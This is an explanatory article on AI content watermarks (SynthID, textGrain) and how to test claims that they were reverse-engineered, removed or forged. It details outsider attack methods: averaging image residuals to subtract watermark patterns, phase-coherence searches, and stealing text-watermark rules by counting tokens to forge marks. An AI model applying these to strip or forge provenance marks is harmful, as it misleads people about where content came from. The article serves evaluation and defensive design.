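# Reverse-engineering proprietary AI watermark detectors: methods, limits and fair tests

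## How AI watermarks and their detectors work, and what vendors keep secret

An AI watermark is a hidden signal that a company places in the images, audio or text its models generate, so that a matching program, called a detector, can recognise the content later. People should not notice the signal, but the detector can measure its strength. Google announced its image watermark, SynthID, in August 2023. Other companies have followed, partly because of the law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required AI providers in its market to mark generated content. Around 190 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the Claude developer's explanation of its own scheme.

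Vendors publish much about their watermarking methods and keep the rest secret. Outsiders still often claim to have decoded, removed or forged these watermarks. Checking such a claim requires knowing what the marking program changes, what the detector computes, and which parts only the vendor has. Two designs from Google DeepMind matter most here. SynthID-Image underlies the watermarks on Google's and OpenAI's images, and SynthID-Text underlies those on Google's and Anthropic's text.

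### SynthID-Image: a mark added to the finished picture

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two trained parts. The encoder takes a finished image and returns a copy with small changes to the pixels. The decoder takes any image and returns a detection score. The encoder needs no information about the model that generated the image, and Google chose this design so that one watermark could cover all its current and future image models. Methods that add the watermark during generation tie it to a particular model, so a company with many models would have to run many detectors.

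Engineers train the encoder and decoder against each other's output. The encoder marks an image, a program then applies a random everyday change (a crop, some compression, a colour filter), and the decoder has to tell marked from unmarked pictures. Write *f* for the encoder, *g* for the decoder, *τ* for the random change and *ℓ* for the penalty on a wrong answer. Training then minimises the average of

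ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where *d* measures the visible difference between the original picture *x* and its marked copy. A larger ε allows a sturdier mark that people are more likely to see. The pattern also depends on the picture. Gowal and colleagues added training terms to reduce the chance that a mark lifted from one image will work on another, so an outsider should not expect to find one fixed stamp underneath every picture.

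Besides the watermark itself, the encoder can embed a payload, a string of bits that may record, for instance, which partner company's system produced the picture. Google handles detection and payload separately, and a damaged picture can still score high on detection after its payload has become unreadable, so scrambling the payload does not by itself remove the watermark. SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, carries 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, and in tests with ordinary alterations the decoder read 99.59% of the individual bits correctly. If errors were independent, all 136 bits would be correct only about 57% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in the worst-damaged pictures, which would raise that share, and redundant coding can repair some of them.

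### SynthID-Text: a tournament between words

Text has no pixels to adjust, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., *Nature*, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's method, SynthID-Text. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and then draws one at random. SynthID-Text changes the source of that randomness. At each step, a program combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a seed, which it uses to assign numbers called g-values to every candidate token. The g-values are pseudorandom, meaning that they look like coin flips to anyone without the key but can be recomputed exactly with it.

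Suppose a model has written "The soup was still" and has three candidates for the next word. This example uses two rounds and treats each word as one token.

| Candidate | Model's probability | g-value, round 1 | g-value, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| warm | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| thick | 20% | 1 | 1 |

The program draws four candidate words according to the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. It might draw "hot", "warm", "hot" and "thick". In round 1, "warm" beats "hot" by 1 to 0, and "thick" beats the other "hot". In round 2, "warm" has a 0 and "thick" has a 1, so the model writes "thick". If two words tie, the program picks one at random.

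Over all possible draws with these g-values, "thick" wins 43.5% of the time instead of 20%, "hot" falls from 50% to about 36%, and "warm" falls from 30% to about 20%. Different preceding words or a different key would produce g-values that favour other candidates. Averaged over all possible g-values, each word keeps the probability the model gave it, so readers see no consistent preference for particular words.

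The detector needs the text and the key. It recomputes the g-values of the words that actually appear and averages them:

score = (sum of all g-values) ÷ (number of words × number of rounds).

If four marked words have g-value pairs (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), six of the eight values are ones, so the score is 0.75. If a person wrote four words without the key, about half the values would be ones, for an average score of 0.5.

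The same mechanism explains where the watermark is weak. If a model is almost certain of the next word, nearly all the entrants in the tournament are that word, so there is almost nothing to choose between. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. Writing code and correcting someone's punctuation also leave the model little choice. Editing weakens the watermark too. Each seed depends on the preceding words, so replacing one word changes its own g-values and those of the next few words. Google's *SynthID* developer documentation reports that the watermark survives cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrase, but that detection confidence can drop sharply after a thorough rewrite or a translation.

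Averaging is the simplest way to score a text. The software Google distributes also includes a Bayesian detector, which developers train on examples from the models that share a watermark. Two people with the same key but different scoring programs can therefore get different results for the same passage.

In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson traces Claude's watermark back through SynthID-Text to a scheme he proposed at OpenAI in 2022. In that scheme, the keyed randomness fully determines the next word, and the same prompt tends to produce the same text.

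OpenAI's own text watermark, textGrain, gives the key less control over the choice of each token. According to OpenAI's help page on provenance signals, the system prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities, balanced so that they average out to the original ones. The key selects a version, and the model then makes a fresh random choice from it. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) sets out the mathematics, including the detection rule proposed in OpenAI's technical report. For each token, the detector computes a number *Y* between 0 and 1, which is spread evenly over that range in unmarked text, and adds up −log(1 − *Y*). In unmarked text each term averages 1, so 300 tokens give a total near 300. Marked text tends to score higher.

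The fresh choice makes the mark harder to detect after editing. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee consider a text of *n* tokens in which editing has left a fraction of about *n*^(−p) still marked, while the model's uncertainty about each word shrinks as *n*^(−q). With a fixed number of adjusted versions, textGrain can be detected in the long run only if p + q is below ½. For Aaronson's scheme, the condition is that 2p + q is below 1. At p = q = 0.3, the older mark is still detectable, but no test can detect textGrain, even with the right key. A heavily edited passage may therefore show no mark because it is past this limit, even if its author learned nothing about the key.

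### From a score to an answer

A detector reports a watermark when an item's score is above a threshold. Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The true positive rate is the share of marked items that the detector reports as marked, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it reports as marked. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but cannot increase it.

With four-word texts like the one above, a detector that reported a watermark at 0.75 or more would wrongly flag 14.5% of unmarked texts, because eight fair coin flips give six or more heads in 37 of 256 cases. A 200-word text would have 400 g-values, and fewer than one in 20,000 unmarked texts of that length would reach even 0.6, provided the values behave like independent flips. Repeated phrases break that condition because the same words in the same order produce the same g-values, so Google's software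 skips recent repeats when it applies the mark. The difference in false positive rates also shows why every vendor warns about short passages. OpenAI notes that the European code of practice does not ask for watermarks in outputs under 200 tokens.

Gowal and colleagues set the false positive rate of SynthID-O's image detector at 0.1% and tested it on 10,000 photographs under 30 kinds of ordinary alteration, such as rotations, filters, noise and overlaid text, some of them in combination. The true positive rate was 99.98% when the strength of each alteration varied at random and 99.72% when every alteration was at its most severe. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten million unmarked pictures would produce 10,000 false alarms. None of the alterations was an attempt to defeat the watermark, so the 99.72% rate doesn't measure how well SynthID-O would withstand a deliberate attack.

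Watermarks in text are much harder to detect. OpenAI wrote 500 prompts in English, translated them into the other 23 official EU languages and measured how often its detector found textGrain in the resulting text. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found the mark in 69.0% of the Spanish samples and 42.2% of the Romanian ones. OpenAI then strengthened the mark in the languages that scored below 60%. At the original Romanian rate, the detector would be expected to miss about six of ten texts even if nobody had altered them, so missing six of ten rewritten texts would not be evidence that rewriting had weakened the mark.

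Some detectors can abstain, which means they return an inconclusive result instead of reporting that a watermark is present or absent. Google's text detector does this with two thresholds. It labels text "watermarked" if the score is above the upper threshold, "not watermarked" if it is below the lower one, and "uncertain" if it is in between. The middle band lets a vendor limit both false positives and false negatives, but it leaves some items undecided. Testers who count "uncertain" as "not watermarked" will record a weakened watermark as a missing one.

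### AI-text classifiers and signed metadata

A watermark detector checks whether an item carries a particular vendor's mark. Services such as Pangram check more broadly whether a machine wrote the text, using classifiers trained on habits of style, which need no key. Anthropic cites AI models' tendency to use the word "quietly" as an example of a habit such a service can detect. A classifier can flag text from a model that has no watermark, and can miss watermarked text with an unusual style. A lower Pangram score after a rewrite is therefore no evidence that the watermark has gone. A Claude detector also doesn't recognise text from another company's model, because that company has a different key and perhaps a different method.

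Signed metadata is easy to confuse with a watermark because vendors often add both to the same files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, sets the standard for this metadata. A C2PA record, or Content Credential, is a cryptographically signed note in the file that can state which tool made the file and when. It holds more detail than a watermark but is far easier to lose, since taking a screenshot or changing the file format can accidentally remove it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the two as complementary, because the metadata supplies context and the watermark may remain when the metadata is gone.

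OpenAI's checking service reports C2PA metadata and SynthID separately. The sample response on OpenAI's *Content provenance* developer page is for an image in which the service detected valid C2PA metadata but not SynthID. A screenshot that reads only "OpenAI's tool no longer recognises this picture" doesn't show which signal has disappeared, or whether the picture ever carried both.

### Who uses what in late 2026

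| Company | Images | Audio and video | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | SynthID | SynthID-Text |
| OpenAI | SynthID and C2PA | SynthID on audio | textGrain, in part |
| Anthropic | C2PA only | none | a version of SynthID-Text |

By 2025, SynthID-Image was marking all of Google's AI-generated imagery and had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, according to Gowal and colleagues. Google's documentation lists SynthID as covering images, audio, text and video, and United Nations University, citing industry coverage in 2026, lists the same four media.

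OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to images in 2024 and adopted SynthID for them on 19 May 2026. It added SynthID to audio on 31 July and announced text marking in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* on 5 October. The text mark applies to ChatGPT in the European Union, and API customers anywhere can switch it on.

Anthropic announced its text watermark on 14 August 2026 and applies it worldwide. It attaches only C2PA metadata to pictures and other files, so anyone who claimed to have removed "Claude's image watermark" would be referring to a metadata label. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text marking for its newest models and for many released before the August deadline. According to the same document, the mark may be unreliable on six of the older models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, when a developer changes the default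 sampling settings.

These exceptions matter for any test because a tester first needs ground truth, which means knowing from a source other than the test whether an item was marked. The product's name is not enough to establish this, since a ChatGPT answer written for a user in Canada may never have been marked.

### What is public and what is secret

The principles are public. Google has published papers on both designs and released code for SynthID-Text that anyone can run. OpenAI has published a technical report on textGrain and plans to open-source the technology. Anthropic names the method it started from.

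None of this gives an outsider the vendor's detector, the program the company itself runs with its real key and threshold. For text, the crucial secret is the key. Google tells developers who use its code to store their watermark configuration privately, because otherwise others could easily replicate the mark. Someone who runs the public code with their own keys has built a substitute detector. It will detect marks made with those keys, but text from Gemini or Claude will score as if it had no watermark. The public code may also differ from Claude's, since Anthropic calls its scheme "a version of" SynthID-Text without specifying the differences.

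For images, the secrets are the weights, the millions of trained numbers that make up the production encoder and decoder. Google's paper explains how its engineers trained the weights but does not include them. All of its benchmark results are for SynthID-O, the variant for partners. Gowal and colleagues publish no matching figures for the system that marks Google's own pictures, so the 99.72% above is evidence about a closely related variant of that system. OpenAI announced that it was adopting SynthID but did not say which variant it had received.

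Vendors also mostly keep their working thresholds secret. OpenAI reports how textGrain performs at a 1% false positive rate, but outsiders cannot work out the current threshold from that. Access to the detectors also varies. Anyone can submit an image to OpenAI's checker, but OpenAI and Anthropic let only approved organisations use their text detectors.

The encoder determines the version of a picture's watermark, and Google has to keep detecting marked pictures once they are in circulation, so several versions will eventually be in use side by side. Google can update the decoder at any time, including in response to a new attack. A picture that passed as unmarked in March may therefore show a watermark in May, even though nobody has changed the file. A test report that omits the date and the detector version cannot be checked against a later report.

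## What "reverse-engineered" can mean, and what each claim needs as proof

Someone who claims to have "reverse-engineered" an AI watermark could mean any of six things: that the watermark is present, that they know part of its structure, that they have rebuilt a working detector, that they can remove the mark, that they can forge it, or that they have the secret key. Proving one of these often doesn't prove another. *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, reports that one developer who claimed to have decoded SynthID conceded that the best result was to confuse Google's decoder until it failed, without erasing the watermark.

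### The watermark is present

The easiest claim to establish with the vendor's detector is that a product marks at least some of its output. If the detector's false positive rate is 0.1% and its errors are independent, three unmarked items in a row would all test positive only once in a billion tries, so three positive results on fresh outputs are enough.

A chatbot's account of the detector's result is much weaker evidence. When journalists at The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot about the same image several times, it first reported a SynthID mark and later denied that Google's AI had made the image. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026), from the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes similar contradictions about a video file.

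Without the detector, testers have to look for statistical traces in the outputs, and the best evidence is a change in one model after its vendor turns the watermark on. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, gave Claude models a sentence containing a long number, asked them to complete it with one of four fruits, and measured how much the choice depended on the number's last digit. In September 2026, when Anthropic listed Claude Sonnet 5 as unmarked, the share of answers naming the fruit the model chose most often varied by 12 percentage points between digits. In November, when Anthropic listed it as marked, the share varied by 47 points on the same prompts.

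A large variation in a single model proves much less. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked, varied by 57 points, but a small open model with no watermark varied by 59 in the same kind of test. A small variation doesn't prove a mark is absent either. Claude Haiku 4.5 still varied by only 13 points after Anthropic had listed it as marked, and Desyatirikov could not explain why.

### Its structure is partly known

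A structural claim might be about how many preceding tokens the watermark depends on, or which image frequencies carry the signal. The minimum evidence is a correct advance prediction about new outputs that would have failed if the structure were different.

In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues developed ways to identify three families of text watermark and then estimate their settings. They validated their tests on open models they had watermarked themselves, so they knew the right answers. Outsiders testing a commercial model have no such answers to check against. Desyatirikov tried to find how many tokens Claude Fable's watermark depends on, but could establish only an upper limit of 14. Even that limit assumes that the observed variation came from the watermark and that Desyatirikov had correctly inferred how Claude divides long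 numbers into tokens.

A pattern that recurs across a generator's watermarked pictures may come from the watermark, the generator itself or the file compression. A tester would need unmarked pictures from the same generator to tell which.

### Someone has rebuilt a working detector

A rebuilt detector must separate marked from unmarked items it has not seen before, at a stated false positive rate. Both groups must come from the same model, or the detector may learn some other difference between them. For *WAVES*, a set of stress tests for image watermarks, An, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained one substitute detector to distinguish marked AI-generated pictures from ordinary photographs. Attacks designed with its help failed entirely against the real detector. The researchers think the substitute had probably learned to recognise generated pictures in general, which could let it score well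 on its own test without measuring the watermark.

Matched unmarked items are hard to find when a vendor marks everything its model produces. They are easier to get for OpenAI's text watermark, because API customers can choose whether to switch it on. The test should also include edited items, because two detectors may agree on unedited text but disagree once someone has rewritten it.

### The mark can be removed

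To show that an edit removed the watermark from a single item, a tester needs the vendor's detector to report the item as marked before the edit and unmarked after it. The edited item must still be usable. The tester must also resubmit an unedited copy at the time of the second check. If the detector no longer finds the mark in that copy, the detector has changed or failed, and the edit may have done nothing.

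A "no watermark" result from a substitute detector is not enough, and neither is an abstention by the vendor's detector.

### The mark can be forged

A convincing forgery test starts with an item whose origin the tester can document, such as a photograph straight from the tester's camera. The vendor's detector should report no mark before the forgery attempt and a mark after it.

Without the first check, an ordinary false positive can be mistaken for a forgery. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the detector. The original results could have arisen without forgery, either because the detector was wrong or because somebody had edited the pictures with AI before the politicians received them.

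A forged mark may also fool the detector but fail a fuller investigation. Gowal and colleagues describe storing a compact numerical fingerprint of each picture a vendor's models generate. The vendor could then require a suspicious picture to match a stored fingerprint as well as carry the right payload. A photograph with a forged mark would have no match.

### The secret key has been recovered

For text, anyone with the key can calculate the g-values of any sequence of words. A claimed key should therefore produce raised scores on new watermarked texts and ordinary scores on unmarked ones, including for word combinations that did not appear in the material used to find the key.

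Passing the test on one text is not enough to show that a key is correct. In the earlier example of a 200-word text with 400 g-values, a wrong key would reach a score of 0.6 about once in 25,000 tries. Someone who tried a million wrong keys on that text would expect about 40 to pass. Testing those keys on a second marked text of the same length would probably eliminate them all.

Successful forgery doesn't prove that the forger has the key. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) tested attackers who had marked texts and knew the watermark's design but not its key. They listed the words that appeared unusually often in each context and wrote new text that favoured those words. Such a list covers only the contexts in the collected texts, whereas a key works for every context.

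SynthID's image detector relies on trained weights and has no equivalent single key. Gowal and colleagues mention hidden keys that a vendor might use to encode payloads. Someone who recovered one of those might be able to read or fake a payload and still have no detector, so anyone making a claim about "the SynthID key" has to specify which secret they mean.

### Which claims imply others

Of these claims, recovering a text watermark's key comes closest to proving all the others. Someone with the key and the published method can build a detector and write text that carries the mark, unless the vendor has changed the method without publishing the change. But people can also detect, remove or forge a mark without learning the key, so doing any of these doesn't prove they recovered it.

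Removing a watermark doesn't require understanding it. Someone who paraphrases a passage replaces many of the word choices that carried the signal, even without knowing which ones they were. Successful removal is also little evidence that someone can forge the mark. In the SynthID-Text experiments in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, the best attacks removed about two-thirds of the watermark's signal, but the best forgeries passed the genuine detector only 6% of the time with one language model and 9% with another, at a threshold that 5% of unmarked texts would pass.

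Rebuilding a detector isn't by itself enough to remove a watermark. *WAVES* also trained substitute detectors on properly matched marked and unmarked pictures, and some became highly accurate. Edits that fooled the substitutes still failed against the real detectors for two watermarks, Stable Signature and StegaStamp, possibly because the real detectors relied on different features of the picture.

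A vendor can plan for attackers to have a detector. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes a text watermark with two keys, one public and one private. As the model writes, a program randomly assigns each token to one of the keys. Attackers with full access to the public detector can target its half of the signal, but in the paper's experiments, a test that combined both keys still detected the watermark. The researchers adapted several watermarks in this way, including SynthID-Text.

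### What the attacker had access to

The same result can be impressive or trivial depending on what the attacker started with. Gowal and colleagues classify attackers by their goal, their access to the system, any secrets they hold, and their limits on queries and computing power. They emphasize access to pairs of original and watermarked pictures, which makes attacks on SynthID-Image much simpler.

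Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public in October 2026, according to *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). The site gives a yes or no answer. Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* reports that Google limits each user to around ten checks a day to hinder people trying to learn how to remove the mark.

| Access | What it allows | Who has it for SynthID images |
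|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Collecting marked pictures, and editing them without feedback | Anyone who uses the products |
| Queries with yes/no answers | Checking whether an edit worked | Anyone, through Google's or OpenAI's checker |
| Queries with scores | Seeing whether an unsuccessful edit brought the picture closer to the threshold | Google; its public site shows no scores |
| Pairs of marked and unmarked versions | Subtracting one from the other to see what the encoder changed | Google, and partners that use its marking service |
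| The encoder | Marking any picture, and making as many pairs as needed | Google, and partners through the service |
| Full model weights | Calculating which pixel changes would lower or raise the score most | Google |

Anyone who has the encoder can "forge" a mark by running the encoder on a photograph. That would fool the detector but would not show that anyone had reverse-engineered the detector.

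Google's security goal covers only part of this table. Google mainly aims to "make black-box attacks computationally infeasible at scale", which Gowal and colleagues consider more achievable than stopping a determined attacker who has the full weights. They consider perfect security impossible. During development, they test SynthID against stronger attacks than they expect in practice, so that weaker ones require a lot of resources.

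"Infeasible at scale" is a much weaker claim than "impossible". If a black-box attack took an hour of computing per picture, one machine would need almost 14 months to process 10,000 pictures. Google could meet its goal even if every removal worked. An attack that took one second per picture would finish in under three hours, which would be a serious failure for Google. Query limits also slow attacks down. If an attack needed 1,000 answers from the detector for each picture, a user with ten checks a day would need 100 days per picture.

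### Turning a headline into a testable claim

TRAILS, a University of Maryland research institute, has an article on its website titled *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*. The headline is too vague to test, because "broke" could mean removed or forged, and "all of them" doesn't identify any watermark. The researchers in the article also disagree about how much failure matters. The computer scientist Tom Goldstein thinks a system is still useful if it catches only some AI-generated content, especially against unsophisticated fakes. Soheil Feizi, whose paper the article discusses, doubts that watermarking is a good use of companies' resources. They could agree on the removal rate and still disagree about whether the watermark was "broken".

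A testable claim of watermark removal has to include the success rate. One successful removal proves little, because even ordinary editing occasionally defeats a detector, as Google's tests of SynthID-O showed.

The rate also depends on the watermark. When *WAVES* rebuilt marked pictures with another image generator, the detector for Stable Signature found only 0.1% of the marks on average. The same treatment left 61% of Tree-Ring marks and 94% of StegaStamp marks detectable.

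The quality limit matters because anyone can remove a watermark by ruining the picture. Heavy blurring defeated Stable Signature as thoroughly as rebuilding did. But on the researchers' damage scale, where 0.9 marks the start of the worst tenth of attacked pictures, blurring averaged 1.20 and rebuilding 0.30. None of the six earlier evaluations they compared with their own had measured detection and picture quality together over a range of attack strengths.

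Cost determines whether an attack threatens Google's stated goal, and the claim needs a date because Google can update its detector.

For a removal method aimed at Google's pictures, a testable version of the headline could be:

> In January 2027, this method removes the SynthID mark from at least 80% of new Gemini pictures, as measured by Google's public detector. Editing takes less than a minute per picture on one graphics card and needs no detector queries. Reviewers who compare the edited pictures with the originals accept at least 90% of them as usable copies.

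A tester could try this on 60 pictures, checking each one before editing, after editing, and again as an untouched copy. That makes 180 checks, or 18 days at ten a day. If the detector stopped reporting the mark in only 30 of the edited pictures, the claim would be false. If it stopped in 46, or 77%, the result would be too close to 80% to decide, and the tester would need more pictures.

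## Learning about a hidden watermark from outputs alone

Anyone who uses an image generator or a chatbot can collect its outputs, and a large collection can reveal patterns that no single output shows. How much an outsider can learn about the watermark this way depends on how much of it repeats across outputs and whether the outsider can separate it from other repeated patterns.

### Averaging pictures

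The first step is to take the scene out of each picture. A denoising program makes a smoothed copy, and subtracting that copy from the original leaves a residual, a faint layer of fine texture, compression errors and any watermark. Suppose each residual *R* is a fixed pattern *F* plus noise *W*, where the noise averages zero and is independent from one picture to the next. For picture number *i*,

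Rᵢ = F + Wᵢ.

The average of *N* residuals is then *F* plus the average of the noise. Independent errors partly cancel, so if the noise in each residual has a standard deviation of σ, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of σ ÷ √N. Averaging 200 pictures makes the noise about 14 times smaller and leaves the pattern *F* at full strength.

If the pattern changes a pixel by one brightness level out of 256 and the noise is ten levels, the noise hides the pattern in a single picture. Averaging 200 pictures reduces the noise to 0.7 levels, just below the pattern. Reducing it to 0.2 levels would take 2,500 pictures, because halving the noise requires four times as many.

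The weak assumption here is that the noise in different residuals is independent. Portraits tend to have a face in the middle and landscapes have sky at the top, and no denoiser removes all of this shared structure. If the noise in any two residuals has a correlation of only 0.01, averaging 200 of them reduces it about 8 times instead of 14, and no number of pictures can reduce it more than 10 times. Averaging leaves a stable pattern that comes from the choice of pictures.

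Yang, Ci and colleagues tried a simpler version on 12 published image watermarks in *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?*. They averaged a set of marked pictures and subtracted the average of a set of unmarked ones. When a watermark added nearly the same pattern to every picture, this left a recognisable shape, such as barcode-like vertical lines for the DwtDctSvd scheme and concentric rings for RingID.

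The researchers had the real detectors, so they could check that these shapes mattered for detection. One test used Tree-Ring, which hides a ring in the random noise that a generator starts from. They measured detection by the AUC, the chance that a marked picture scores higher than an unmarked one, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. After they subtracted the averaged pattern from Tree-Ring pictures, the AUC fell to 0.24. Tree-Ring had survived much heavier attacks, and researchers had thought it changed the picture's content. The averaging exposed a faint ripple that hardly depends on the content.

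Subtraction can succeed even when the pattern has been learned inaccurately. The Tree-Ring detector still found 14% of the marks when the subtracted pattern was averaged from 5,000 pictures, but only 8% when it was a crude average of five. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower detection rate to image content left in the crude pattern, which did extra damage to the pictures.

### Phase coherence

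Averaging produces an image of the pattern, and phase coherence measures how consistent the pattern is. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, which fixes the spacing and direction of its crests, an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is where the crests fall. Take one frequency and let φ₁, φ₂, …, φ_N be its phases in *N* pictures. Draw each phase as an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction φ. The phase coherence *C* is the length of the average arrow:

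C = |e^(iφ₁) + e^(iφ₂) + … + e^(iφ_N)| ÷ N.

If the crests fall in the same place in every picture, *C* is 1. If they fall at random, the arrows mostly cancel, and *C* averages about 0.89 ÷ √N for N pictures. With 88 pictures, chance gives a coherence of about 0.09 at any one frequency.

If a frequency was chosen in advance, a coherence of 0.5 across 88 pictures would be very strong evidence against chance, since random phases would reach it less than once in three billion tries. But people who search for a watermark usually check every frequency and keep the best ones, as public decoding attempts such as reverse-SynthID do. A grey picture of 512 by 512 pixels has about 131,000 distinct frequencies. If their phases were random and independent, around 40 of them would reach 0.3 by chance, so a list of 40 "carrier frequencies" at that level would not be evidence of a watermark. Even one frequency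 at 0.5 would be strong evidence against chance, because random phases would produce one in fewer than 1 in 25,000 such searches.

High coherence can therefore rule out chance, but it can't identify the source of the pattern, because anything that puts the same wave in the same place in every picture will raise coherence.

### A watermark or a trace of the generator?

Image generators leave fixed patterns in their output even without a watermark. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018) applied the averaging method above to images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an early kind of image generator. The average of a few residuals was mostly leftover image content. As the number of residuals rose to 512, the average settled into a stable, nearly periodic pattern that differed between the two generators studied.

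According to *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018), the pattern arises because every picture from a generator passes through the same fixed sequence of filters. Retraining the same design from a different random start produces different filters, and so a different pattern. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) repeated the averaging with 1,000 residuals per generator and found strong peaks at particular frequencies for every GAN it examined. Investigators can use such patterns to identify which GAN made a picture by correlating the picture's residual with the stored average for each GAN, according to the review *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025).

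Someone who averages a few hundred Gemini pictures and finds sharp, coherent peaks may have found SynthID, a trace of Google's generator, or both.

*Beyond Generation* (2026) provides more recent evidence for the same conclusion. The researchers asked Gemini to identify AI-generated faces. It recognised 90% of its own pictures when they carried SynthID without the visible logo, and 100% after the researchers had removed the logo and rebuilt the pictures to neutralise SynthID. They attribute this to traces of the generator, which the rebuilding probably amplified. This explanation assumes that the rebuilding disabled SynthID, but even if it didn't, the result shows that recognition can improve after an attempt to destroy the watermark.

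Only unmarked output from the same generator can show whether a pattern is the watermark. If the pattern also appears in that output after the same resizing and compression, it isn't the watermark. The ideal comparison is the same picture just before marking, but Google adds SynthID after its models finish a picture, so that version exists only inside Google. OpenAI's users can partly substitute pictures made shortly before the company adopted SynthID in May 2026, as long as neither the image model nor the file processing changed at the same time.

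Photographs and scans are a poor control when looking for a watermark in generated images. *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) compared real scientific images with the output of several generators, including Google's Nano Banana Pro. Images from every generator had more fine detail, measured as high-frequency energy, than the real ones. The researchers attributed this to printing flaws, scanning noise and paper texture, which soften real images. Comparing generated images with real ones like these would therefore show a large difference whether or not the generated ones carried a watermark.

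A trained classifier needs the same control. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) built one that identifies the watermarking scheme used on a single picture, with an accuracy of 87.8% to 95.3%. They worked with eight published schemes and could mark as many training pictures as they liked. Outsiders can't mark their own pictures with SynthID because they lack the encoder. If they train on Gemini pictures and photographs instead, the classifier may only learn to recognise generated pictures, as probably happened in *WAVES*.

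### What the designer can do about it

Averaging recovers only the part of a watermark that all the pictures share, so the most direct defence is a watermark that varies with the picture. If an encoder brightens a certain pixel by one level in half of all pictures and darkens it by one level in the other half, the average change is zero, however many pictures an outsider collects.

Averaging recovers only the part of a watermark that is common to all images, and there may be no such part. When Yang and colleagues averaged the differences between originals and copies marked with HiDDeN, a scheme that adapts the watermark to each image, the result converged to a blank. Across the adaptive schemes they tested, detection accuracy stayed above 0.95 after they subtracted whatever pattern they had found. SynthID was not among the 12 schemes in their study. Google trained it to make each watermark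 depend on its image, but Gowal and colleagues don't report how much of the watermark is still common to all images, so averaging might recover some of it.

Using several keys can also blur the average. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024), the preprint of the averaging paper, tested a mix of pictures carrying three different Tree-Ring patterns. The detection AUC after subtraction rose from below 0.2 to above 0.7, a substantial improvement but still well short of reliable detection.

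If a generator produced the same picture twice with different marks, an outsider could subtract one copy from the other to see how the marks differ. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend that the same prompt and random seed always give exactly the same marked picture. But some requests have predictable results, so an outsider may be able to guess the unmarked picture and subtract it from the marked one to estimate the mark. For these requests, Gowal and colleagues recommend some randomness in the marking, so that similar but not identical pictures receive different marks.

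A plain black picture, the most predictable result, is attractive to an outsider because there is no scene to remove. Any departure from black must come from the generator, the file processing or the watermark. Gowal and colleagues point out that a vendor can leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked, although they don't state whether Google does. If Google does, a pattern in Gemini's black pictures cannot be SynthID. Even if Google marks them, an outsider may still learn little from the pattern about the mark on a street scene, because the mark depends on the content. Submitting the black picture to Google's public detector is an obvious first check.

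These defences have to be in place early. According to Gowal and colleagues, it is difficult to make the marks more varied, or harder to extract, once an encoder is in use. Updating the decoder also doesn't change the marks in pictures already in circulation, so a common pattern that someone extracts today could remain valid for those pictures for years.

### Estimating the rules of a text watermark

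An outsider can study a text watermark by counting words, since text has no fixed grid of pixels to average. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) applies this approach to "red-green" watermarks, the leading type at the time. These schemes use a secret key, and usually the last few tokens, to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. They then raise the probability of green tokens, and the detector tests whether a text contains more of them than chance would explain.

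The attack assumes that the outsider knows the scheme but not the key, and has no access to the detector. The researchers collected 30,000 responses from a marked model and compared them with text from an unmarked one. For example, if the marked model follows "with a very" with "gentle" 6% of the time and the unmarked model does so 3% of the time, the ratio of two suggests that "gentle" is green in that position. Repeating the comparison for many contexts gives an approximate copy of the marking rules, without the key.

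Most contexts are too rare for this. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows a trillion three-token sequences, while 30,000 responses of at most 800 tokens contain no more than 24 million tokens. The researchers got around this by using a feature of their main target, a scheme called SelfHash. Its lists depend on the candidate token and at most one of the three preceding tokens. Counts for single tokens were therefore informative too, and far more plentiful. Without these extra counts, the attack's success fell from around 80% to below 50%.

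To measure success, the researchers had another model write text that favoured the suspected green tokens. On average, more than 80% of these forgeries passed a quality check and were flagged as watermarked by the real detector, which was set to flag one in 1,000 ordinary texts by mistake. Collecting the responses would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024.

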